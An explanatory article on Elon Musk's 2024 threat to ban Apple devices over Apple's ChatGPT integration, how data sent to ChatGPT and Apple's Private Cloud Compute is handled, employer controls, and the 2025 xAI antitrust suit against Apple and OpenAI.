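# Musk's 2024 threat to ban Apple devices over ChatGPT, and the lawsuit that followed

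## June 2024: Apple's announcement and Musk's threat

On 10 June 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns the social network X, threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. Apple had announced the same day that newer iPhones, iPads and Macs would be able to pass users' questions to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the AI company OpenAI. Musk called this a security violation. His own AI company, xAI, had a competing chatbot, Grok. In August 2025 xAI and X Corp, which operates X, sued Apple and OpenAI on a different ground. According to PBS, they alleged that Apple and OpenAI were teaming up to thwart competition in AI. Apple settled in September 2026, and the case against OpenAI is due before a jury in March 2027.

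### What Apple announced

Apple made its announcement at the Worldwide Developers Conference, a yearly event in California where it presents new versions of its operating systems. Most of the news concerned Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhone, iPad and Mac. In its press release, Apple (2024) described features that would rewrite and summarise text in nearly any app, pick out urgent emails and generate pictures. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would take actions across apps and use information on the device about its owner. For instance, if a user asked when a parent's flight lands, Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking.

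Apple's own models do this work, and many of them run entirely on the device. Heavier requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple designed so that it could neither keep nor read the data. ChatGPT does not run on those servers.

The OpenAI integration, which Apple calls the ChatGPT extension, was separate and optional. When a question looks suited to ChatGPT, Siri asks the user for permission before sending it with any accompanying document or photo, then presents the answer. The extension also works inside Writing Tools, Apple's system-wide editing feature, where ChatGPT can draft text and make images. OpenAI (2024) announced the same terms that day. The extension would use GPT-4o and be available free without an account, and ChatGPT subscribers could connect their accounts to use paid features. Both companies promised that OpenAI would not store requests, though ChatGPT's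 data policies would apply to anyone who connected an account.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told the conference audience that "you are in control over when ChatGPT is used", a statement that MacRumors' *Elon Musk Threatens to Ban Apple Devices Over ChatGPT Integration* presented alongside Musk's posts. OpenAI was the first partner, but Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company planned to offer other AI models later, according to Booth (2024), in *‘They’re Selling You Down the River.’ Musk Slams Apple Deal with OpenAI*.

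Much of the later dispute was about the phrase "at the OS level". An operating system is the software that runs a device and that every app depends on. Someone who installs the ChatGPT app has to open it and type or upload something there. OS-level integration makes ChatGPT available from Siri or a text field without a separate app. To an engineer, the phrase can also suggest that outside software has ongoing access to the files and activity of the whole device, which Apple had not announced. According to Axios' *Musk threatens to ban employees from using iPhones*, it was unclear what Musk meant by the phrase and whether most software developers would apply it to Apple's plan.

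Most people who looked at how the ChatGPT integration worked thought it was a small step. Electrek, a news site that covers Tesla closely, compared it to having the ChatGPT app on the phone and being able to prompt it through Siri. In *Big Mad Over OpenAI and Apple*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler saw it as a new interface for something iPhone users could already do, and likened it to the Twitter integration Apple had built into iOS 5 more than a decade before.

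### Musk's history with OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and several others, as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. He gave it $38 million over its first years. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) recounts that the founders had concluded by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money, and that Musk left the board in 2018 after the others opposed his bid for control. He unveiled xAI in July 2023. In March 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the founding mission, and OpenAI responded by publishing emails in which he had supported a for-profit entity. He moved to drop the suit on 11 June 2024, the day after he threatened Apple and a day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He gave no reason, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Drops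 OpenAI Lawsuit, Threatens Apple Ban*. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) notes that he filed a new suit in federal court a few months later. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had missed the statute of limitations deadline. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his statement that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

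### The posts and the corrections

Musk began posting on X less than two hours after Apple's presentation. He wrote that if Apple integrated OpenAI "at the OS level", Apple devices "will be banned at my companies", and he called such integration "an unacceptable security violation". Visitors would have to "check their Apple devices at the door", and the companies would keep the devices in a Faraday cage. *Elon Musk says he’ll lock iPhones in an electromagnetic cage* (Pringle, 2024) reproduces these posts in full. A Faraday cage blocks electromagnetic signals, including cellular, wireless internet and Bluetooth, according to Market Realist. A phone inside a working cage therefore cannot send or receive.

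Wccftech's *Elon Musk Threatens To Ban OpenAI Powered Apple Devices* reports that Musk next replied to a post by Tim Cook about Apple Intelligence. "Don't want it," Musk wrote. Digital Trends quotes him as telling Cook to "stop this creepy spyware" or see every Apple device banned "from the premises of my companies". The reply changed Musk's condition slightly. His first post left room for Apple to say that its plan was not OS-level integration, whereas the reply to Cook treated the announced product as grounds for a ban.

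Musk then wrote that it was "patently absurd" that Apple "isn't smart enough to make their own AI" and yet could guarantee that OpenAI would protect its customers. He said Apple "has no clue what's actually going on" after it hands the data over, and added, "They're selling you down the river." In another post, about consent, he wrote, "Nobody actually reads the terms and conditions." He also shared a meme in which Apple and OpenAI divide up data from an iPhone. When a user said they wanted a "Grok phone", Musk replied that if Apple really put "woke nanny AI spyware" into its operating system, "we might need to do that!" He called a joint phone with an Android manufacturer "not out of the question".

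X users corrected at least two of the posts through Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes and other users vote on whether they are useful. Electrek remarked that notes on Musk's posts seldom survive the voting because his fans mark them down. One note appeared under his reply to Marques Brownlee, a popular technology reviewer on YouTube, in which Musk had said that handing data to a third party's AI did not protect privacy. *Elon Musk’s threat to ban iPhones is fact checked* (Cuthbertson, 2024) quotes the note as saying that this "misrepresents what was actually announced" and that ChatGPT was "entirely separate, and controlled by the user". Brownlee also replied, saying Cook had told him that no data goes to OpenAI without the user's explicit permission. The other note concerned Musk's remark that Apple could not make its own AI. iMore's *Elon Musk humiliated with Community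 Note on his own X post* pointed to the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple had built to run on the device, and to a much larger one for its servers.

### Three different claims

The posts run together three claims that deserve separate treatment, since the corrections dispose of some of the material and leave the rest standing.

Musk's claim that data would leave the device and go to OpenAI was true of requests that a user agreed to send to ChatGPT, as Apple itself said. The meme implied that iPhone data would flow to OpenAI more generally, but nothing in the announcement supported this. The personal features that looked most intrusive, such as Siri knowing about a relative's flight, ran on Apple's models. Musk also claimed that OpenAI trains its models on whatever people give ChatGPT; Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk is wrong about Apple Intelligence security* responded that both companies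 had ruled this out for data sent from Siri.

Musk's second claim was that Apple had no means of policing OpenAI. The point was reasonable, although he supported it with the false premise that Apple did not make its own AI. A company can build excellent models and still be unable to see what happens on another company's servers. Siegler granted that Apple may not know OpenAI's inner workings, but replied that the user, not Apple, chooses to hand over the data. That answers a complaint about consent but does little to answer one about verification, because a user who taps "yes" knows even less about OpenAI's servers than Apple does. Only OpenAI could keep the promise not to store requests, and how far anyone can check it depends on technical and contractual details that Apple had mostly not published in June 2024.

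The threatened ban depended on the third claim, that building ChatGPT into the operating system is worse than offering it as an app. Sam Pullara, a venture capitalist, objected on X that the user approves each request separately and OpenAI gets no access to the device. Musk replied, "Then leave it as an app." This is a weak security argument. An employee who pastes a confidential document into the ChatGPT app sends it to the same company as one who lets Siri pass it on, and the app was already available for the iPhones that Musk's staff carried. Still, people who would never have looked for a chatbot may carelessly approve a prompt that appears during ordinary use. The remark about terms and conditions suggests this argument, but Musk did not develop it, and he gave no example of data that the extension would expose and the app would not.

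### Motive, and whether he would act

Commentators disagreed about whether Musk had misunderstood the announcement. Electrek's writer thought Musk had probably not watched the presentation and had reacted to what he read about it on X. Siegler thought Musk understood the product "just fine" and was angry because it would bring OpenAI many new users. He doubted that Musk would have complained if Apple had offered the same link to xAI, whose latest valuation the Washington Times (2024) put at around $24 billion. Axios also described a long feud between Musk and Apple. Its latest round had begun the previous year, when Apple paused its advertising on X after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post.

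The case that Musk's worry was sincere got less attention. *Musk Threatens to Ban Apple From His Companies After OpenAI Deal*, a page from the aggregator Improve the News that sets opposing readings side by side, includes the argument that OpenAI lacks Apple's record on privacy and could be a weak link that leaves the devices open to compromise. Booth placed the posts amid wider alarm that spring about AI and personal data, when Microsoft was criticized for a feature that regularly captured users' screens and Meta for new terms that let it train on years of user data. Musk had also publicly attacked OpenAI in February 2023, some months before he unveiled xAI. Axios, however, recalled a Reuters report that Tesla employees had spied on customers through the cameras in their cars, which is hard to reconcile with strictness about other companies' privacy.

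Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, defended the company against the charge the next day (Kopytoff, 2024, *OpenAI's Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk*).

On balance, competition explains more of what Musk wrote than data security does. Whether Apple would "leave it as an app" makes little difference to where a confidential document ends up, but a great deal to a competitor whose own chatbot would remain an app while ChatGPT was built into Siri. Fortune (2025) described the integration as a prominent placement on hundreds of millions of Apple devices. The later antitrust suit fits this reading, but it is weak evidence because an antitrust complaint has to be about competition, whatever the plaintiff's other concerns. Musk may also have distrusted OpenAI with data, having been at odds with its leaders for six years.

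Few observers expected Musk to carry out the threat. Axios noted that he makes many promises and threats and often fails to follow through, but that he had the power to act on a whim. Siegler called a ban "very unlikely" but not impossible, and wondered how employees would take it. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Tweeted a Thing* complained that Google News had roughly 100 articles within 18 hours about something that probably would not happen. Some of those articles blamed Musk's posts for a fall in Apple's share price, although the price had risen strongly after a brief dip.

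The Washington Times called the legality of a ban "questionable" and predicted an antitrust or discrimination suit unless Musk could prove that ChatGPT was a serious security risk. The newspaper cited no statute and quoted no lawyer. The discrimination theory especially needs more support, because banning a brand of phone doesn't single out a group of people.

No evidence has emerged that any of Musk's companies banned Apple devices after the ChatGPT extension shipped in December 2024.

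## What happens to data sent from an Apple device to ChatGPT

An iPhone with Apple Intelligence can handle a request itself, send it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers or, if the user agrees, pass it to OpenAI. Musk's complaint was about OpenAI, but the other routes help in judging it because they show how much protection Apple thought a request needed on servers it controlled.

### On the device

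Apple gives Priority Notifications as an example of a feature that runs entirely on the device. A model on the phone identifies which alerts look urgent without sending them to any company, so no company can keep them. Outside researchers can check this fairly well by buying a phone and inspecting its hardware and software.

According to the October 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Siri may send a question that needs a web search to Apple's ordinary servers, and Apple stores the query to improve its products unless the user has turned this off. Apple also records the category of each request and whether it succeeded. It may keep these records for up to two years, under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. If the user turns on Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant in iOS 27 that is still in beta, Private Cloud Compute may first analyse the request to work out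 whether the phone can answer it.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's servers have to decrypt what users send before a large model can process it, so privacy depends on how Apple built those servers. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted, might one day make decryption unnecessary, but the security firm Trail of Bits judged in *PCC* (2024) that it could not yet handle models of this size.

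Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a phone sends a request to Apple's own servers. The phone gets a short list of available servers and checks each one's certificate, along with cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and the machines that distribute the traffic cannot. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address (the number that identifies its internet connection). A single-use credential proves that the sender may use the service without revealing who the sender is.

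The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no general logging system and no remote shell, which engineers normally use to log in to a server and inspect it. Its storage also gets new random encryption keys at every restart, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

Apple also lets outsiders check the software. It lists every production version in a public log from which it cannot remove an entry without detection, and it publishes the software for researchers to examine. Phones send data only to servers whose software matches the log, so Apple would have to publicly list a version that secretly recorded users' questions before that version could receive any. Apple may publish the software up to 90 days after logging it, so researchers might find the problem late. Still, this is far more than cloud companies usually offer.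 Trail of Bits called the design exceptional, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) was most impressed by the combination of technical enforcement and outside verification.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding requests. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that the new machines will meet the same requirements and that it will keep control of the software. An Apple executive likewise told reporters that Apple devices may communicate only with software that Apple has signed, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). However, Apple said the Google servers would get the full protections gradually over a summer preview period, so the early version lacked some of them.

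Apple's privacy protections for its own servers don't cover ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's servers with OpenAI's software. In a paper promoting those protections, Apple argued that when a cloud AI service promises not to log data, researchers generally can't verify the promise and the provider often has no durable way to enforce it. A new version might add logging that nobody outside notices, or an engineer might copy user data while fixing an outage. The paper did not name OpenAI, but the description fits the company, which Apple had announced as a partner the same week.

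### A confidential PDF, with and without an account

Suppose an employee has a confidential contract open as a PDF and asks Siri to have ChatGPT list the termination clauses. Siri asks for permission to send the file, and the employee agrees.

If the employee has not connected a ChatGPT account, OpenAI receives the question and the contract. Under the December 2025 terms in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, it also receives details such as the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the IP address but passes on a general location derived from it, which OpenAI can use to prevent fraud and comply with the law. OpenAI receives nothing tied to the employee's Apple Account. These measures hide who is asking but do not change the contract, so OpenAI still receives the names of any parties listed in it.

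OpenAI may use the material only to fulfil the request. It may not train models on it, and may not store it "unless required under applicable laws". OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* gives much the same account, but describes the purpose as providing a "safe response", which presumably allows for automatic safety checks. Apple keeps the category of the request and the approximate size of the answer. If the employee has opted in to help improve Siri, Apple may also log the audio and transcript of the question.

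If the employee has connected a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary policies replace these limits. OpenAI may log the question, the contract and the session history, and may train on them. The exchange appears in the employee's chat history. The employee can opt out of training through the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but this doesn't stop OpenAI from storing the contract. If the employee deletes the chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons.

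OpenAI does not train on data from company ChatGPT accounts by default, and on the Enterprise plan the company's administrators control how long conversations are kept. A company account may be better for an employer because the employer has its own agreement with OpenAI and can enforce it. The strictest published limits apply to employees who use ChatGPT without an account, but those limits come from a deal between Apple and OpenAI to which the employer is not a party.

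An employee can easily lose the no-account protections by accident. If they start a conversation through Siri and continue it in the ChatGPT app or on the website, OpenAI's general privacy policy applies from that point.

### The legal exception and the 2025 court order

BGR's *Apple Intelligence Offers Improved ChatGPT Privacy, But There's A Catch* quotes Apple's terms from autumn 2024, which barred OpenAI from storing requests or responses, without exception. The version of Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* dated 13 May 2025 includes an exception for applicable laws. The change may only have made explicit a limit that already applied, since a private contract can't excuse a company from obeying a court.

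On the same day, 13 May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) explains that the court thought even short-lived data could become important evidence once a lawsuit had begun. The shared date may be a coincidence, as Apple could have drafted its new wording well before then.

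The order to preserve data arose from the lawsuit by The New York Times and other plaintiffs. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as most developers using the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their inputs and outputs. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but a limited set of data from April to September remained in restricted storage for legal purposes. OpenAI presented this as a continuing demand by the Times, while Duane Morris describes it as a condition of the court-approved agreement.

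OpenAI didn't mention Apple's integration in its statement, so it is unclear whether the order covered requests from Apple devices. 9to5Mac's *Here’s how Apple Intelligence keeps privacy in mind versus the competition* (2025) argued that it did not, because zero-retention customers were exempt and OpenAI had agreed not to keep Apple users' data. That is plausible for people without an account, but it is the site's inference, and neither company has publicly confirmed that a zero-retention agreement covers Apple's traffic. If none does, the legal exception in Apple's terms would have allowed OpenAI to keep the data.

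The order probably covered people who had connected a personal account, because it applied to consumer accounts generally and OpenAI saved their Siri conversations in the same history as their other chats. In the PDF example, an employee who used a personal account in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening could not have counted on OpenAI deleting the contract. Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage, because paying customers might move to providers whose retention promises the order didn't override.

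### How the consent prompts have changed

In June 2024 Apple said Siri would ask before sending anything to ChatGPT, but the released product did not always ask. The ChatGPT extension was off by default. When it was on, Siri asked for confirmation if it determined that ChatGPT might help, but users could turn this confirmation off in the settings, and a request that began with "Ask ChatGPT" was sent without it. Someone who had turned off confirmation might therefore send a question to OpenAI without deciding to do so at that moment. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, which covers iOS 26 and iOS 27, Siri will still ask before it sends photos or files, even if users have skipped the confirmation for text.

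Consent became stricter with Siri AI. Users can't turn the confirmation off, and OpenAI tells them to ask for ChatGPT explicitly before sending a prompt, photo or file. The new Siri app also requires users to choose ChatGPT explicitly. In *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, Mendes (2026) found that the June beta of the app started with Siri, and users had to press and hold the text field, then choose ChatGPT from a menu.

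In May 2025, Apple said in its terms that, apart from a general location, OpenAI would receive "only the request and attachments" from someone without an account. By December 2025, the terms also listed the time zone, device type and other details. Apple may have begun sending more data or describing more fully what it already sent.

### Musk's claims against the record

The limits on what leaves the phone are mostly technical. Apple's software keeps the extension off until the user enables it, shows the prompts, hides the IP address and withholds the Apple Account. Users can check part of this in the exportable Apple Intelligence report, which lists requests sent to extensions and to Private Cloud Compute. Nothing Apple has published since 2024 supports Musk's suggestion that OpenAI gets iPhone data more generally.

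Musk's claim that Apple can't see what OpenAI does with the data holds up much better. The bans on storage and training rest on a contract. In *What is Apple's AI doing with your data?*, a June 2024 analysis for CNN, Fung described the storage promise as a concession OpenAI had made in its agreement with Apple, and warned that "all bets are off" once a user connects an account. Axios' *What Apple's AI knows about you* also traced the promise to the agreement. TechTarget's *OpenAI and Apple's partnership, explained* listed, among other concerns, how Apple would verify that OpenAI deleted anything. Apple's published terms state what OpenAI "must" do but include no audit or technical check. The praise from Trail of Bits and Willison doesn't help Apple here, since it was for Private Cloud Compute.

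Under its contract with Apple, OpenAI would risk a lawsuit and the loss of a very large partner if Apple caught it storing requests. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But an employee who sends a PDF to ChatGPT has to trust that these risks deter OpenAI, whereas researchers can check for themselves how Private Cloud Compute handles data.

For people without an account, the evidence suggests that OS-level integration is better for privacy than an app. BGR concluded that Siri gives them more privacy than the ChatGPT app, and 9to5Mac called Siri the most private way to reach OpenAI's models. The two routes are about equally private when a personal account is connected. The option to turn off confirmations gave some support to the worry about careless approval, though less for files and even less under Siri AI. 9to5Mac had also acknowledged in autumn 2024 that third-party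 services like ChatGPT strained Apple's usual privacy practices.

### What an employer can do

The strongest institutional support for Musk's worry comes from the US Defense Department. Its security rule for iPhones and iPads, *Apple iOS/iPadOS 26 must disable ChatGPT connection for Apple Intelligence*, warns that the feature "increases the risk of compromise of sensitive DOD information" and rates the problem as medium severity. The rule requires the connection to be switched off but lets the devices stay in use. The University of Texas at Austin's policy, *Apple Intelligence*, similarly permits requests that stay on the device or go to Apple's servers but blocks outside AI services.

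Both rely on device management, the software an organisation uses to set rules for its phones and computers. Apple offers three controls. An employer can block external AI services such as ChatGPT from working with Siri. It can forbid signing in, which forces the extension into anonymous mode and logs out anyone already connected. Or it can require staff to sign in to one approved company workspace. In the PDF example, the first control stops Siri from sending the contract, the second keeps it out of a personal chat history, and the third puts it under the employer's agreement with OpenAI.

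An employer that blocks the extension also has to restrict the ChatGPT app and website, because staff can still use ChatGPT through them. Employers can turn off individual features, but an Apple product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, that no setting limits staff to AI that runs on the device.

Personal phones are harder for organisations to control than company ones. When the first Apple Intelligence features arrived in 2024, Microsoft, which sells a device management service, told customers that Apple provided no way to manage them on employees' own iPhones and iPads. Apple later added a switch for blocking ChatGPT that worked without "supervision", a mode that gives an organisation deeper control of a device, but warned that this would change. According to Relution's *External Intelligence Settings*, the setting that replaces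 the switch from version 26.4 requires a supervised device, though some older switches still apply to phones enrolled under Apple's lighter scheme for personal devices.

Device management can't control visitors' phones, so they are the one case where Musk's plan to collect devices at the door would accomplish more. A visitor could photograph a whiteboard and send the picture to ChatGPT through the extension. But the visitor could also do this with the ChatGPT app on an Android phone, and Musk did not propose banning Android phones.

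## August to November 2025: the antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025 Musk attacked Apple again, this time over competition. On the evening of Monday 11 August he asked on X why the App Store would not put X or Grok in its "Must Have" section when X was the top news app in the world and Grok was fifth among all apps. "Are you playing politics?" he wrote. He then accused Apple of making it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place, called this "an unequivocal antitrust violation" and said xAI would take immediate legal action. The Associated Press's *Musk says he's suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025) noted that he gave no further details.

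Apple replied that its store was "fair and free of bias" and that experts chose the curated lists using "objective criteria", which the company did not describe. Sam Altman called Musk's claim "remarkable", given allegations that Musk manipulated X to help his own companies. According to Axios' *Musk-Altman rivalry devolves into lawsuit threats, insults in social media brawl* (2025), Grok's automated reply on X supported Altman's position.

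The charts did little to support Musk's case. On the morning of 12 August, Fortune (2025) found ChatGPT first among free apps in the United States, Grok sixth and Google's Gemini 57th. Associated Press listed ChatGPT seventh that morning, behind apps including TikTok and two dating apps, probably because it used a chart of revenue instead of downloads. More awkwardly for Musk, Fortune also noted that two other AI apps, DeepSeek and Perplexity, had already reached first place. Axios dated both to 2025, which was after the ChatGPT extension shipped.

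That disproves the "impossible" claim but does not answer the question about the "Must Have" section, because Apple's editors pick that list and a rival can climb the download chart without appearing on it.

### The complaint

X Corp. and xAI sued two weeks later, on 25 August, in the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. xAI had bought X that March for $33 billion, according to CTV News. The companies named Apple and three OpenAI companies as defendants and asked for a jury trial. Their *Complaint* (2025) opens by describing "two monopolists joining forces" to keep innovators out.

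The central allegation concerned the ChatGPT extension. The plaintiffs said an "exclusive arrangement" had made ChatGPT the only generative AI chatbot built into the iPhone, as quoted in a later ruling on evidence, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026). The App Store grievance became supporting evidence, as the plaintiffs said Apple reinforced the arrangement by featuring ChatGPT on its "Must-Have Apps" list and pushing rivals down. Knobloch reported in *AI competition and app store rankings* that they counted X, as a "super" app, among the disadvantaged apps.

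The plaintiffs sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolizing a market, or attempting or conspiring to do so. A company doesn't violate either section just by being very large or by winning most of a market with a better product, so the plaintiffs had to show that Apple and OpenAI had done something improper to gain or keep their positions. They asked the court to stop the arrangement and award "billions in damages". The passages quoted by the court don't give a more exact figure. Federal law triples the damages an antitrust plaintiff proves.

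### Two markets

A court must decide which products compete with a company's own before it can measure the company's power. Those products make up the relevant market. The usual test is to ask what customers would switch to if the price rose somewhat or the quality fell. Since many people use chatbots for free, quality matters more than price here.

X Corp. and xAI alleged that Apple held 65% of the US smartphone market and OpenAI 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. Courts rarely find monopoly power when a company holds less than half of a market, and both alleged shares exceed that usual minimum.

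The chatbot market is the easier one to challenge, because someone who types a question into a search engine may get an AI-written answer without opening a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that people put 100 questions to chatbots and ChatGPT answers 80 of them. If a court decided that another 60 questions answered by AI search belonged in the same market, ChatGPT's share would fall from 80% to 50%, even though users' habits hadn't changed.

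### How the arrangement is supposed to cause harm

According to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration*, the plaintiffs claimed that AI had "blindsided" Apple, which turned to OpenAI in a "desperate bid to protect its smartphone monopoly". They argued that building ChatGPT into Siri sends iPhone users' prompts to OpenAI, which uses them to improve ChatGPT, and that competitors without access to those prompts can't reach the scale they need to catch up. On this account, Apple is safer too, because one of those competitors might have produced an app good enough to make the choice of phone unimportant.

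A chatbot company that sees more questions learns where its answers fail, and can train its next model on the corrections. Judge Amit Mehta accepted a similar argument about search engines in August 2024, in the US government's case against Google. He ruled that Google had unlawfully kept its monopoly through deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and that the extra queries helped it stay ahead.

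ChatGPT on the iPhone fits this argument badly, because OpenAI has promised not to train on requests from people who haven't connected an account. If it keeps that promise, those prompts won't improve its models. Prompts from connected personal accounts still can, but neither Apple nor OpenAI has published how many people connect one. OpenAI might also gain customers, since someone who first uses ChatGPT through Siri may later install the app or pay for a subscription. That is a real marketing advantage, but the plaintiffs' argument rests mainly on the prompts. The stricter OpenAI is about Apple users' data, the weaker the antitrust case becomes and the less reason Musk had for his 2024 threat.

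It is also uncertain whether competitors lose scale. OpenAI had most of its lead before Apple was involved. CTV News described ChatGPT as the fastest-growing consumer application in history in the months after its launch in late 2022, two years before Apple shipped the ChatGPT extension. The plaintiffs can reply that antitrust law also forbids propping up a lead that a company earned fairly. But xAI had its own ways to reach users. It bought X partly to improve its chatbot's training, and Musk had put Grok into Tesla's cars, so xAI is a less sympathetic plaintiff than a small chatbot company with no social network would have been.

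The remaining step is about "super apps", which combine services such as messaging, payments and shopping. WeChat in China is the best-known example. If people do most things on their phones inside one app, and it works equally well on a cheap Android phone, an iPhone becomes easier to give up. A federal appeals court took similar reasoning seriously in 2001, when it held that Microsoft had illegally protected Windows by obstructing Netscape's web browser, which might have let programs run on any operating system.

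Microsoft, however, was trying to weaken the product that threatened it, while Apple was giving ChatGPT more users. ChatGPT also runs on Android, and with 80% of the chatbot market, it looks like the best candidate to make phones interchangeable if any chatbot is going to. It is hard to see why Apple would protect itself by helping ChatGPT grow. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Apple needed a good chatbot quickly to keep people buying iPhones and accepted the longer-term risk. That explains why Apple wanted ChatGPT, but not why it would want to keep Grok out.

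Apple moved to dismiss the suit on 30 September, calling the claims "speculation on top of speculation", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025). That description fits the super-app argument best. The argument about prompts is more concrete, and evidence about connected accounts could test it.

### Was the deal exclusive?

Exclusive dealing is an agreement by a firm to buy from only one supplier or sell to only one customer. It is common and usually lawful. For example, a restaurant that serves only one brand of cola has probably made such an agreement. Exclusive dealing becomes unlawful when it shuts competitors out of so much of the market that it substantially harms competition.

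Apple's first defence was that its deal with OpenAI was not exclusive. MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025) quotes its motion as calling the deal "expressly not exclusive" and adding that Apple was widely known to want other chatbots as partners, which Apple had said on the day it announced the extension. "Choosing one partner first is not unlawful," Apple told the court. It also accused X Corp. of demanding that it work with every chatbot at once, "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations", in a passage that 9to5Mac quoted. This somewhat overstated the demand, since the plaintiffs mainly objected that Apple had let in only one company.

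The plaintiffs relied on what had happened in practice. By November 2025, seventeen months after the announcement, Apple still had no comparable arrangement with another chatbot company, though it was reportedly working to bring Gemini to Siri. In a brief of 4 November, Apple replied that X Corp. had conceded the main point, that no exclusivity agreement existed, and was relying only on the fact that no other chatbot was integrated and many had been denied. According to MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025), Apple said the plaintiffs could name no court that had accepted such a theory, and that the agreements in every case they cited demanded exclusivity "expressly or in practice".

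The plaintiffs can still argue that the agreement was exclusive "in practice." A contract can allow a company to deal with others but make doing so too expensive, for instance by ending a large payment as soon as a second supplier appears. Much therefore depends on the contract between Apple and OpenAI, which was not public. If its terms rewarded Apple for keeping competitors out, or penalized it for letting them in, the phrase "expressly not exclusive" would not help Apple much. Without such terms, Apple has much the better argument, because being slow to sign a second partner does not amount to an agreement to have only one.

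### Grok's rejected request

xAI also said that it had "sought an integration" with Apple Intelligence and that Apple had refused. This is hard to square with Musk's position in June 2024, when he told Apple to leave ChatGPT as an app. He may have trusted his own company with the data and not OpenAI. But he had objected to OS-level integration itself as well as to the company behind it.

Under US law, even a dominant company may generally choose its business partners, with narrow exceptions. In one of the few successful cases, a ski resort operator had withdrawn from a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor. Apple had no existing arrangement with xAI to withdraw from, so the refusal is more useful to the plaintiffs as a clue to what Apple and OpenAI had agreed than as a violation in itself.

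Apple could also defend the refusal by showing that adding Grok was impractical. The plaintiffs asked for OpenAI's source code, which they said they needed to prove that Apple could integrate Grok or several chatbots at once. OpenAI answered that it had already handed over a technical description of the relevant interfaces, and offered to rule out any infeasibility argument based on the code. In January 2026 Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused the request. He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and said the plaintiffs still had "ample opportunities" to gather evidence on feasibility by other means.

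Apple might also have refused for safety reasons. MacRumors reported that in January 2026 Apple privately threatened to remove Grok from the App Store unless xAI stopped it from producing nude and sexualized deepfakes. This happened too late to explain a refusal made before August 2025, but it makes Apple's reference to "safety considerations" seem less like an argument its lawyers added later.

### How much of the market the deal closed

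Even an exclusive deal is lawful if the share of the market it affects, called foreclosure, is too small. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court said a violation of Section 1 usually requires foreclosure of roughly 40% or 50%, although less may be enough against a monopolist under Section 2. Judge Mehta found that Google's default deals covered about half of US search queries.

A rough calculation shows how the ChatGPT extension might compare. Suppose Americans make 100 chatbot requests, 60 on phones and 40 on computers. If Apple's alleged 65% share also holds for phones in use, 39 of the requests come from iPhones. The extension would handle only some of those 39, because some iPhones are too old for Apple Intelligence and many requests on the rest go through apps and browsers, where Grok can compete. All of these numbers except the 65% are illustrative, and for simplicity they leave out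 the extension on Macs.

| Of 100 chatbot requests | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Made on iPhones | 39 | 39 |
| Made on iPhones that run Apple Intelligence | 19.5 (half) | 39 (all) |
| Made through Siri or Writing Tools | 3.9 (a fifth) | 19.5 (half) |

Foreclosure is about 4% in the low case and 20% in the high case, both well below the usual range. To get near 40%, the plaintiffs would have to count every chatbot request on an iPhone, including those people type into the Grok app. Many people who use ChatGPT through Siri would presumably have chosen it anyway, given its 80% share.

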